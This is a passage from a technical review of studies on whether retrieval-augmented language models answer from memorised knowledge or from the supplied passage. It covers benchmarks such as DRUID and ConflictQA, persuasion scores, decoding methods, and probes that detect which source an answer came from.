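Older systems show the effect without that option. When Shaier and colleagues gave six BERT-era models a random passage, the models kept 68% to 83% of their known answers on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 39% to 67% on medical questions. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. *DisentQA* (2022) tested models trained to give one answer from memory and another from the passage. Even the answers from memory were slightly less accurate with a random passage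 than with none.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, scores the unrelated run by giving a model one point if it repeats its no-passage answer and zero otherwise. For real search queries, it takes the irrelevant paragraph from the same Wikipedia page as the correct one, choosing whichever looks most relevant to the question. This resembles the mistakes of a real search program, but it mixes the effect of extra text with the effect of text on the same subject. For a question about Norway's capital, using both a page about pianos and a page about Norway that omits the capital would separate the two effects.

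Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, ran a similar test of verbatim memory. They gave three models the beginnings of 50,000 web texts from the Pile and measured the probability each model assigned to the next 32 tokens of each text. They repeated this with the most relevant document from a collection placed before the text, then with the least relevant. They counted a text as extractable if the log-probability of its continuation was above −16, an average of −0.5 per token.

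Texts far above the threshold almost always stayed extractable, whatever came before them. Most changes occurred in texts close to the threshold. Adding a document pushed more of these below it than above, but some texts became extractable only when a document preceded them. If facts behave like verbatim text, the unrelated run matters most for facts that the model barely remembers.

### Both sources inside the model

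So far, this report has assumed that each answer has one source, even when nobody can tell which. Studies of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, make this doubtful. Earlier researchers had sorted influential heads into memory heads, which favour the remembered answer, and context heads, which favour the one in the prompt.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off attention heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, while it answered questions about capitals. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false capital after a one-sentence contradiction, so these heads seemed to push the answer towards memory. With a longer, coherent false passage, removing two of the four had the opposite effect. Removing one of these two lowered the false capital's probability by 0.17 and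 raised the true capital's by 0.09. The same head can therefore push the answer towards memory with one passage and towards the context with another.

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) seems to conflict with this result. It used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to follow particular names through the layers, and reports that distinct sets of heads carry the two kinds of knowledge. The results may be compatible, because what a head carries is different from how removing it affects the final answer.

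Both papers find traces of both memory and context in the model during a conflict. The NeurIPS paper reports that traces of conflicting knowledge remain across the layers, while knowledge on which the two sources agree gradually accumulates and influences the output more. If this holds for the original Norway passage, memory and context both contribute to "Oslo", and there may be no single answer to which of them produced it.

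A model can also give the passage's answer while the remembered one is still recoverable. When Li and colleagues gave one of their models coherent false passages about capitals, it named the true capital only 1.1% of the time. After they used an older method to remove selected attention heads, it did so 88.1% of the time. Capitals were the best case, and the method recovered none of the true answers about book authors. The experiment also can't show that the remembered capital was influencing the answer before the heads were removed.

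Memory can affect an answer without supplying its value. *MemoReason* (2026) put fictitious entities into documents and found that models answered questions about them less accurately. On reasoning questions, the models' wrong answers matched the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so the models were seldom reciting from memory. Familiar names seem to have made the original documents easier to work with. A rule that compares values would miss this help because it would label the correct answers "context".

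Even a clear label covers only the value that the experimenter edited. If a model writes "Bergen has been Norway's capital since 1814" and the passage contains no date, "Bergen" came from the passage and "1814" from memory. The safest reading of a "context" label is that the passage determined the disputed value, and the safest reading of a "memory" label is that the model gave the remembered value instead.

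### Measuring influence by degrees

A label also hides how close the contest was. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, replace it with two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q measures how far that context shifts the answer probabilities:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

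The sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here in units called nats. The susceptibility score of a question is its average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

The baseline p(a | q) is the average of the answer probabilities over the contexts, not the probability from the run with no passage. Suppose Oslo and Bergen are the only possible answers and the three passages in the table are equally likely. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

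| Passage | Probability of "Oslo" | Probability of "Bergen" | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Edited | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average (the baseline) | 0.70 | 0.30 | |

The edited passage's persuasion score is 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.70) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.30) = 0.53. The susceptibility score is the mean of the three persuasion scores, 0.32. The unrelated passage scores 0.15 even if it leaves the closed-book answer unchanged, because the edited passage has shifted the average towards Bergen.

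Suppose the edited passage raised "Bergen" to only 0.53. Greedy decoding would still give "Bergen" and the label would still be "context", but the edited passage's persuasion score would fall from 0.53 to 0.25 and the question's susceptibility from 0.32 to 0.16. The label doesn't show that the model might answer from memory again if Oslo were slightly more plausible or the wording were different.

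Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia models with questions about 122 kinds of fact. Contexts that mentioned the subject were significantly more persuasive than contexts that didn't for at least 95% of the open question types. The link between the scores and the models' actual answers was weaker. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, contexts that the model followed in its answers had significantly higher scores for 59% of open question types, but only 34% of yes–no types. The researchers also approximated each answer by its first token, which is crude for names that begin alike.

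The scores depend on which contexts the experimenter includes, so they are comparable only between studies that use similar sets. They also don't identify why an answer changed. A passage that confuses the model into answering "Trondheim" can score as high as one that leads it to accept "Bergen". Hagström and colleagues avoid the dependence on a set of contexts with a graded score that measures how the answer probabilities change when the context is added. But neither approach solves the problem of overdetermination. If the model already gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.99 without a passage, the original passage can raise it by at most 0.01, whether or not the model uses the passage.

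## Whether artificial conflicts predict behaviour on real documents

An experimenter edited the Oslo page to contradict the model's memorised answer, but most pages that a search program returns don't contradict it, and many only touch on the question. The rate at which a model answers from memory on edited pages could therefore be a poor predictor of its rate on real pages, even if every label is correct.

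### What real evidence looks like

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two artificial datasets with DRUID, their own dataset of evidence from the web. DRUID pairs 1,329 claims, mostly from fact-checking sites, with 5,490 pieces of evidence. To collect the evidence, they searched Google and Bing for each claim, used a ranking model to pick the most relevant passages, and added the fact-checker's summary. Crowd workers then judged whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide. They judged half of the evidence insufficient, a category the artificial datasets don't have.

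One of those datasets is CounterFact, whose claims come from templates, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". Its evidence either repeats the claim or gives the correct employer. The other is ConflictQA, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, which has two longer passages for each answer the model gives from memory, one supporting the answer and one contradicting it.

| Average for the evidence | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
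|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Similarity to the claim (shared words, 0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Contains a hedging word | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B | 173 | 7.6 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so predictable text scores low. CounterFact differs from real evidence in every row of the table. ConflictQA is close to real evidence in similarity and fairly close in length, but its passages have half the perplexity and far fewer hedges. An artificial passage can therefore be unrealistic because it is too strange, or because it is too predictable and has too few hedges.

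Two of these figures need some caution. A few extreme sentences probably raise CounterFact's average perplexity a lot, since the standard deviation is 538. DRUID's evidence also repeats claims less often than raw search results would, because Hagström and colleagues removed sentences that nearly copied the claim. Without this step, the ranking model tended to return little besides near-copies.

### How often real evidence contradicts the model

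Hagström and colleagues counted memory conflicts by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether each claim was true without showing it any evidence. They recorded a conflict when the model's verdict was the opposite of what the evidence indicated. They report conflict rates of 97% for CounterFact, 71% for ConflictQA and 58% for DRUID, but the ConflictQA rate is for refuting evidence and the other two are for supporting evidence. The last column of the table combines both kinds of evidence, using the published counts.

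| Dataset | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.4% | 2.6% | 50.0% |
| ConflictQA | 28.8% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| DRUID | 58.1% | 7.1% | 24.5% |

Artificial passages contradict the model's verdict 50% of the time by design, because each claim comes with one passage for it and one against it, and any firm verdict contradicts exactly one of them. Real evidence with a clear stance contradicted Llama's verdicts about half as often. Of everything the search returned, including insufficient and irrelevant evidence, 12% contradicted them.

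Even 24.5% may overstate how often real evidence contradicted something Llama had memorised. Without evidence, it labelled 92% of the refuted claims false, but also 58% of the supported ones. Many of its verdicts on the supported claims could come from a general tendency to label claims false when they sound like rumours. Because fact-checkers choose disputed claims, the rate for everyday questions could be quite different.

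### Which findings carry over to real evidence

Hagström and colleagues also measured how much the evidence moved each model. They compared the probabilities of the answers "True", "False" and "None" with and without the evidence. Each change counts as a share of the largest change possible in its direction:

ΔP = (P_with − P_without) / (1 − P_without) for a rise, and (P_with − P_without) / P_without for a fall

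A rise from 0.42 to 0.78, for example, gives 0.36/0.58, or 0.62. The context-use score adds the change for the answer the evidence supports and subtracts the changes for the other two. In the published results, the score runs from −3 to 3, and a negative score means the evidence pushed the model away from the answer it supports.

| Model and evidence | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
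| Llama-3.1-8B, supporting | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refuting | 0.40 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| Pythia-6.9B, supporting | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, refuting | −0.30 | −0.66 | 0.03 |

On both artificial datasets, the two models used supporting evidence more than refuting evidence, which often backfired. On DRUID, clear evidence no longer backfired, but only Llama reversed the pattern and used refuting evidence far more. Pythia still used supporting evidence more. Hagström and colleagues say their later benchmark, CUB, confirms with more models that context use differs between model families.

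Their abstract also says that artificial data inflate context use, but for Llama this depends on the prompt. With the main prompt, which they had tuned on 390 DRUID examples, Llama's average score was higher on DRUID (0.84) than on CounterFact (0.74) or ConflictQA (0.71). With a plain prompt and no solved examples, its average score was lower on DRUID (0.34) than on CounterFact (0.57) or ConflictQA (0.56).

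Several properties that seemed to matter in artificial passages predicted little on DRUID. For ConflictQA's supporting passages, the best predictor of context use was the share of the claim's words that reappeared in the passage. This share varied about as much on DRUID, but its correlation with context use was low. References to outside sources predicted little on either dataset. Length was an exception, since Llama used long refuting evidence less on both datasets.

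The source of the evidence better predicted how much the models used it. Both models made more use of refuting evidence when it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suspect that fact-checking articles combine several helpful features, such as direct wording and multiple arguments. These are only correlations, but they suggest that matching artificial passages to real ones on a single property won't make the results match.

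### Methods that help on artificial conflicts

If artificial conflicts represented real ones well, a method that makes models follow edited passages should help about as much with unedited passages. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on both kinds of passage.

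One of them, context-aware decoding, computes the probability of each possible next token with the passage (p₂) and without it (p₁). It scores the token as log p₂ + α(log p₂ − log p₁), which favours tokens that the passage made more likely. Yuan and colleagues' own method, COIECD, uses the entropy of the model's predictions to guess which tokens involve a conflict, and applies this score only to those. It scores the rest as log p₁ + α(log p₂ − log p₁). With α = 1, the value in their experiments, this equals log p₂, so those tokens get ordinary decoding.

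The table shows the change in exact-match accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary decoding. Counterfacts contains passages edited with the method of Longpre and colleagues, and the other three datasets keep their original passages.

| Dataset | Context-aware, LLaMA2-13B | COIECD, LLaMA2-13B | Context-aware, FLAN-T5-3B | COIECD, FLAN-T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfacts | +7.1 | +6.6 | −6.3 | +3.0 |
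| Natural Questions | +0.3 | +0.9 | −7.1 | +2.8 |
| SQuAD | +2.0 | +2.6 | −2.6 | +2.6 |
| StrategyQA | +4.4 | +4.7 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

For LLaMA2-13B, the gain from context-aware decoding almost disappeared on Natural Questions, partly because many unedited passages don't conflict with the model's memory. The method lowered the score by 5.6 points on questions with those passages and raised it by 2.1 points on questions with conflicting ones. That increase is still less than a third of the gain on edited passages, so the non-conflicting passages don't fully explain why the gain was smaller on Natural Questions.

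The opposite happened on StrategyQA, a set of yes–no questions, where the method gained 20 points on conflicting questions, far more than on Counterfacts. The comparison is imperfect because Yuan and colleagues seem to count a question as conflicting whenever the model can't answer it correctly by itself, even if the model simply doesn't know the answer. Still, the artificial result poorly predicted the size of the gain in both cases.

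In the most realistic of their tests, the quality of the search affected scores far more than the decoding method did. This test used the single best passage from a search program for each conflicting question in Natural Questions. Ordinary decoding scored 16.8%, context-aware decoding 16.2% and COIECD 16.8%. Filtering out the irrelevant passages raised ordinary decoding to 34.9% and COIECD to 35.8%.

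### Real documents that contradict the model

Kortukov and colleagues (2024) tested models more directly, using real documents that contradict the answers they give from memory. According to *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), the study found that models correct their answers more reliably than artificial tests suggest. However, models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared somewhere in the document.

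Real documents that contradict a model's remembered answer probably often contain that answer too, because a document that reports a change often mentions the old value. Suppose a model's remembered answer is that Argentina are the football world champions, and the search returns an article reporting that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. If the model answers "Argentina", it may have ignored the article, or it may have taken the wrong team from it. The article's mention of Argentina may also have made the remembered answer easier to recall. The usual rule would label the answer "memory" in all three cases.

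A second edit can help to show whether the model answered "Argentina" from memory or because the article mentions it. The experimenter replaces Argentina with Brazil as the losing finalist and leaves Spain as the winner. If the model still answers "Argentina", the name came from memory. If it switches to "Spain", the mention of Argentina contributed to the first answer, and if it answers "Brazil", it probably misread the article. Using real documents therefore makes the rate more realistic but individual answers harder to label.

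### The same conflict in different tasks

Deployed models also do more than answer short factual questions. Sun and colleagues varied the task while holding the facts constant. They chose questions with at least two acceptable answers, each supported by an existing passage, and identified which answer each model favoured. They used the passage supporting the rival answer as a plausible contradiction, and had GPT-4o rewrite the passage supporting the favoured answer to create an implausible one.

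Conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it hurt performance much more when the model had to answer from the passage alone or from memory alone. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it. That share fell to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

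The 33.7% is surprising because Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5, a later model, followed a one-sentence contradiction only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction. Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, which may account for some of the difference. It could also be that the questions in *Task Matters* have more than one acceptable answer, so switching to the passage's answer may be reasonable. Nobody has tested both kinds of passage on the same model and questions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using longer, real passages.

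The gap between 33.7% and 71.8% is similarly hard to attribute to plausibility alone, because GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages, whereas the plausible ones already existed. The result still agrees with the earlier finding that more distant substitutes raise the memory rate.

In a fifth task, which resembled ordinary RAG, the prompt contained one passage for each answer, and the model had to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible, and the other five models also did better with implausible contradictions. This fits the result from Luo and colleagues, whose models flagged impossible claims more often than plausible ones.

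Context and memory can also conflict when a model grades answers. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (a kappa of 0.79) than they agreed with each other (0.90). It marked one answer wrong for repeating a passage's dangerous advice on toothache, even though the answer matched the expected "yes". Researchers who use a model to score conflict experiments should check that it isn't grading from its own knowledge.

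### When a model writes the misleading passages

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter the passages for 2,250 questions, then tested the same model on those questions with the altered passages. It answered 63.0% correctly with ordinary RAG and 78.1% with a five-step prompt that asks it to state the passage's answer and its own, then find and resolve the conflict.

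They repeated the test on three Claude models with the same passages:

| Model | Ordinary RAG | Five-step prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 78.1% | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 81.2% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.6% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 82.0% | 2.6 |

The gains on the Claude models are much smaller, and the researchers ran no paired significance tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that passages written by Gemini mislead Gemini more than they mislead other models. That is plausible, but the Claude models may also have known more of the answers, and the paper gives no closed-book scores for them. Having each model write passages for all the others would help settle this.

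These accuracies don't measure how often a model answered from memory either. Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly with no passage, so the supposedly misleading passages helped it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many altered passages still contained enough evidence to find the true answer, so a correct answer could have come from the passage. The same problem inflated the first memory rates of Abbas and colleagues.

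The five-step prompt also lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. On these figures, the prompt would beat ordinary RAG only if more than 54% of the passages were misleading. Context-aware decoding has the same weakness, and an experiment that contains only conflicts can't reveal it.

The most dramatic result comes from 500 questions about common misconceptions, for which Chen and colleagues supplied the misconception itself as the retrieved passage. Ordinary RAG scored 15.0%. They call this an "upper-bound compliance test" and say that it doesn't measure how often a search program would return such passages. The 85% error rate also doesn't measure how often the passage misled the model. They didn't ask these questions without a passage, so some of the errors may have been the model's own, and their scoring counted hedges and refusals as incorrect.

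### A correct label can still give the wrong rate

None of this makes the source labels wrong. If the model answers with a well-chosen substitute such as "Bergen", the answer came from the passage, even if a search program would never return such a passage. The label is valid because the experimenter controls the prompt, which is easier to do with an artificial passage than with a real one.

Even if every label is correct, the memory rate in an experiment can differ from the rate in deployment, because each is an average over a particular set of passages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers from memory 5% of the time when a contradicting passage is blunt and 20% of the time when the passage is hedged. If 90% of the passages in an experiment are blunt, the memory rate is 6.5%. If only 40% of the contradicting passages in deployment are blunt, the rate there is 14%.

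Reweighting would fix this example because hedging is the only thing that matters in it. The weak correlations on DRUID suggest that for real passages, adjusting for length, similarity or hedging alone would leave much of the error in place.

The memory rate also covers only cases of conflict. If 24.5% of clear evidence contradicts the model, as for Llama on DRUID, and the model answers from memory in 14% of those cases, its answer contradicts the evidence about 3.4% of the time. Estimating how often users will see such answers requires both numbers, and an experiment that creates its own conflicts can measure only the memory rate.

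### Checks before applying a rate to real use

A quick first check is to compare the perplexity of the artificial passages with that of real search results, using the model under test. The passages in the two sets should be similar in length, and medians are safer than means because a few strange passages can dominate an average. Much higher perplexity in the artificial passages suggests clumsy edits, and much lower perplexity suggests text that is smoother than what people write. Similar perplexity isn't enough to show that the artificial passages are realistic, because they can still differ from real ones in hedging or in how directly they answer the question.

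Facts that have changed since the model's training provide real conflicts. The experimenter keeps the facts for which the model's closed-book answer is the old value, then collects articles that report the new one. Articles that also mention the old value should go in a separate group, for the reason given in the Argentina example. These facts aren't a neutral sample either. According to Hagström and colleagues, *DynamicQA*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that RAG has the most trouble with facts that change.

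Studies should report results for artificial and real conflicts separately, with the number of cases in each. Context-aware decoding gained 7.1 points on Counterfacts and 0.3 on Natural Questions, and the average of 3.7 is far from both. Where possible, both sets should use the same questions, with an edited passage in one set and a real passage that contradicts the model in the other. Any difference in how often the model answers from memory then comes from the passages, not the choice of facts.

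## Using conflict labels to train and test source detectors

Labelling an answer by substitution requires editing the passage and running the model again, which is too slow to do for every answer a RAG system gives. A source detector would instead infer the source of an ordinary answer from the model's probabilities or internal activations. Conflict labels are useful for training and testing such detectors because the experimenter knows the source of each labelled answer. The main danger is that a detector may predict the labels well for the wrong reason, such as having learned which subjects are famous.

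### Training a probe

A common kind of detector is the linear probe. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "Norway's capital city is Bergen. Norway's capital city is" and records the activations at one token in one layer as a list of numbers, x. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for which

P(memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is high for memory answers and low for context answers.

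Context answers usually far outnumber memory answers, so the experimenter has to balance the classes. Among the decided answers that Abbas and colleagues collected from Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that always predicted "context" would be right 91.8% of the time. Randomly dropping context answers until the two classes are the same size lowers this detector's accuracy to 50%.

The test set should also contain kinds of questions that the probe has never seen. Models rely on memory much more for questions about official languages than for those about company headquarters, so a probe could score well just by recognising which relation a question is about. The experimenter has to hold out whole groups of similar relations rather than single ones, because ParaRel has near-duplicates such as "capital of" and "capital city of".

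The training and test sets should also have no subjects or objects in common. If Norway appears in a training question about its capital and a test question about its language, the probe may just have learned to associate Norway with the label "memory".

The last precaution is a control probe on a token that comes before the edit. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the first "Norway" can't depend on "Bergen". A probe that predicts the source from that token is using the subject rather than the conflict.

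### Results from four models

Tighidet and colleagues followed this procedure with Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They sorted ParaRel's relations into eight groups, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth, holding out each group in turn. Balancing the classes left about 2,000 of roughly 10,000 prompts per model. They probed each layer's attention output and two stages of its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. They took these activations at the false object and at the subject and relation in the repeated sentence.

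The best probe predicted the source correctly 87% of the time. It used layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, at the last token of the relation. The control probes scored about 50% on all four models, so the first token alone wasn't enough to predict the source.

The 87% is the highest accuracy among roughly a thousand combinations of model, layer, component and token, so chance probably raised it somewhat. It also depends on which context answers the balancing step randomly dropped. When Tighidet and colleagues varied this choice, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points in some cases. The average across groups weights each group by its size, so the geographic group, with 2,815 examples, counts far more than the smallest, which has 6.

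Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*) ran the same kind of probe on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its macro-F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight, was between 0.64 and 0.76. That is well above guessing but lower than 87%, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

The control could also be stronger, because the first token is sometimes only "The", which contains no information about the subject. A probe at the last token before "Bergen" could use the whole subject and the relation, but not the contradiction. I expect this probe to beat 50%, since the subjects of memory answers were more common in the Pile. Its score would show how much of the 87% comes from familiarity with the subject.

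Conflict labels have another ambiguity that no choice of test set removes. The answers labeled as context are exactly those that repeat a name from the prompt. The probe reads the relation token, just before the model answers, so it may be detecting that the model is about to repeat a name. Such a probe would label "Oslo" as context whenever the passage contains "Oslo", even if the model answered from memory.

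Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, because probes at the false object also beat chance, and the model processes that token before it reaches the question. But Tighidet and colleagues tested only contradictory prompts. They leave to future work the prompts that agree with the model's memory, which are the ones most users would want a detector for.

### Detecting a conflict and predicting the answer

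A probe can detect that a passage contradicts the model's memory without predicting which answer the model will give. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes for these two tasks on Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B. The input to each probe was the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe 20 times with different random seeds and kept the training and test questions separate.

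The conflict probe classified passages as contradicting or supporting the model's memory. On Llama3-8B, its accuracy at detecting conflicts was at chance in the early layers and reached about 90% near layer 14. The source probe used only the contradicting passages and predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or the one from its memory. Its accuracy peaked later, around layer 16 or 17.

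Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict. The order of the peaks is consistent with this, but a peak only shows where a linear probe can read the information most easily, which may not be where the model selects the source.

The conflict probe may also be detecting clumsy editing, because in the main dataset, built with the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues, the contradicting passages are the edited ones. Llama2-7B showed the same trend on ConflictQA, whose passages don't come from find-and-replace, so editing is unlikely to explain the whole trend. A cleaner check would be to make harmless edits, such as replacing a name with an alias, and test whether the probe detects a conflict.

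They also found a difference between sources that can be detected without a trained probe. In layers 20 to 30 of Llama3-8B, the hidden states were more skewed when the model answered from the passage, meaning that a few large numbers dominated the rest. The overall size of the hidden states did not differ significantly. The source may not explain this difference, because the questions a model answers from memory may differ from the others in many ways, any of which could affect the skew.

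### Switching neurons off

Probes only find correlations. Testing for a causal effect requires changing part of the model and checking whether the answer's source changes. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Copying Modulation* with entropy neurons in the last layer of five models. These neurons write mostly in directions that contribute almost nothing directly to the token scores. They therefore have little effect on how the possible next tokens rank, but they affect how evenly the model spreads probability among them.

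The researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average over the dataset, then checked whether each answer's label (context, memory or undetermined) changed. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets containing the same number of neurons. The table gives the share of answers that changed in each way, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Any change of category | From memory to context | From undetermined to context |
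|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama3-8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context and play a significant role in whether the model answers from context or memory. The neurons do seem to have a small effect, since the change was larger than for at least 91% of the random sets in every model. But in three of the five models, the random neurons moved more answers from memory to context than the entropy neurons did. Most of the effect is on undetermined answers, which an experiment with only two labels would have discarded.

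The result also depends heavily on the replacement value. On Llama3-8B, setting the neurons to an unusually high value instead of their average changed the category of 99.5% of answers. These results do not make entropy neurons a promising basis for a source detector.

### Ten methods on the same claims

Several existing methods measure how a passage affects an answer, though none was designed to find the answer's source. Abbas and colleagues used their conflict labels to compare ten of these measures on six models. They reimplemented each method's underlying quantity rather than running the published systems.

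| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | how much the passages change the probabilities at the disputed token | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy | how much the passages reduce uncertainty at the disputed token | 0.788 |
| ConSens | how much the passages change the perplexity of the whole sentence | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | how well the cited passage alone supports producing the claim | 0.674 |
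| Sentence likelihood | how much the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | the total drop in probability from removing each passage in turn | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | the largest drop from removing any one passage | 0.613 |
| Necessity | the drop from removing the cited passage | 0.594 |
| Entailment | whether the passages support the claim | 0.514 |
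| TrustMargin | likelihood margins, meant for choosing between memory and evidence | 0.462 |

The best two methods compare the model with and without the passages at the exact token in dispute. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does this for the two probability distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Du and colleagues also use KL divergence for their persuasion score. Measuring over a whole sentence works less well, probably because most of its words have nothing to do with the disputed value.

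These averages give every model equal weight, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, which produced only six memory answers. Without it, the best two methods average about 0.77, so the ranking doesn't depend on that model. A more elaborate form of passage removal also does poorly. ContextCite, which estimates each passage's influence from 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507 when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B.

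The scores at the disputed token overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because the experimenter knows which token to check. A deployed detector would have to check every number in the answer. When Abbas and colleagues did this on Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The detector ranked the disputed value first in 51.3% of answers, compared with 26.3% by chance.

A detector also shouldn't use the same edit that created the label. If the experimenter labels an answer by putting Bergen in the passage, a detector that measures how the model responds to that change is largely repeating the labelling step. Abbas and colleagues tried editing the passages to support a competing value. The only informative version that didn't reuse the labelling edit scored 0.656, slightly below its controls.

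### Why probes can work where output probabilities fail

The same comparison seems to contradict the work on probes. Abbas and colleagues measured probability and entropy at the disputed token with the passages present, and on five of the six models these signals did no better than chance. They conclude that a detector reading the model's state while it generates an answer is "reading the wrong quantity". But the probes of Tighidet and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues read that same state, with the passage in the prompt, and predict the source fairly well.

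Both results can be right because output probabilities contain much less information than hidden states. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 in two cases, once because it recalled the fact from memory and once because it copied the passage. A detector that receives only this probability can't distinguish the two cases. A hidden state in Llama3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, some of which could differ between recall and copying even when the final probability is the same.

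Probes also benefit from training on labelled examples, while the entropy and probability scores are fixed formulas. Tighidet and colleagues used a single false sentence in each prompt, while Abbas and colleagues used five retrieved passages. Abbas and colleagues didn't test any method that reads hidden states or attention, and they acknowledge that such methods could capture information that the output doesn't. Their result therefore rules out only two simple output scores, not every detector that works during generation. Training a probe on their claims and comparing it with the entropy change would show how much the hidden states add.

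### What the model knew and what it used

Even the best of the ten methods may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Norway without a passage, and gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.95 and one other city 0.05. The entropy is about 0.20 nats. For the capital of an obscure district, it spreads its probability evenly over ten towns, and the entropy is 2.30 nats. A clear passage raises the leading answer to 0.99 in both cases and lowers the entropy to about 0.06 nats, a drop of 0.14 for Norway and 2.24 for the district.

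The detector would label the Norway answer as coming from memory because the drop is small. But the model already knew the capital, so the drop would be just as small if the model had copied "Oslo" from the passage.

The data from Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.776 over all claims, 0.651 for claims whose value the model could produce without a passage, and 0.812 for the rest. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal measures what information is stored in the model rather than which source it used to answer.

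The gap between 0.651 and 0.812 is weak evidence by itself because the higher figure rests on only six memory answers. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.54 to 0.77 and 0.60 to 1, which overlap considerably. The counts are stronger evidence, since 29 of the 35 memory answers were for values the model could produce without a passage, compared with 191 of the 390 context answers. Asking the closed-book question and labelling every known value "memory" would therefore give an AUROC of (29/35 + 199/390)/2, or about 0.67. This rule uses no information about the passage, yet it achieves more than half of the signal's advantage over guessing.

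To test whether a detector identifies the source the model used, the experimenter should match answers on closed-book confidence, pairing each memory answer with a context answer whose original value had nearly the same probability without a passage. For example, a model might give both "Oslo" and "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, then keep "Oslo" when the passage is edited to contradict it but replace "Canberra" with the false value. A detector that relies only on this confidence can't separate such pairs and will score about 0.5. A higher score means that the detector uses something else, which may be the source.

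Splitting claims into known and unknown controls for confidence only roughly, because a known value might have a closed-book probability of 0.5 or 0.99. Some of the remaining 0.651 could therefore still come from confidence. Closer matching requires more data. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 13.2% of known values, so collecting 200 memory answers would take about 1,500 known claims.

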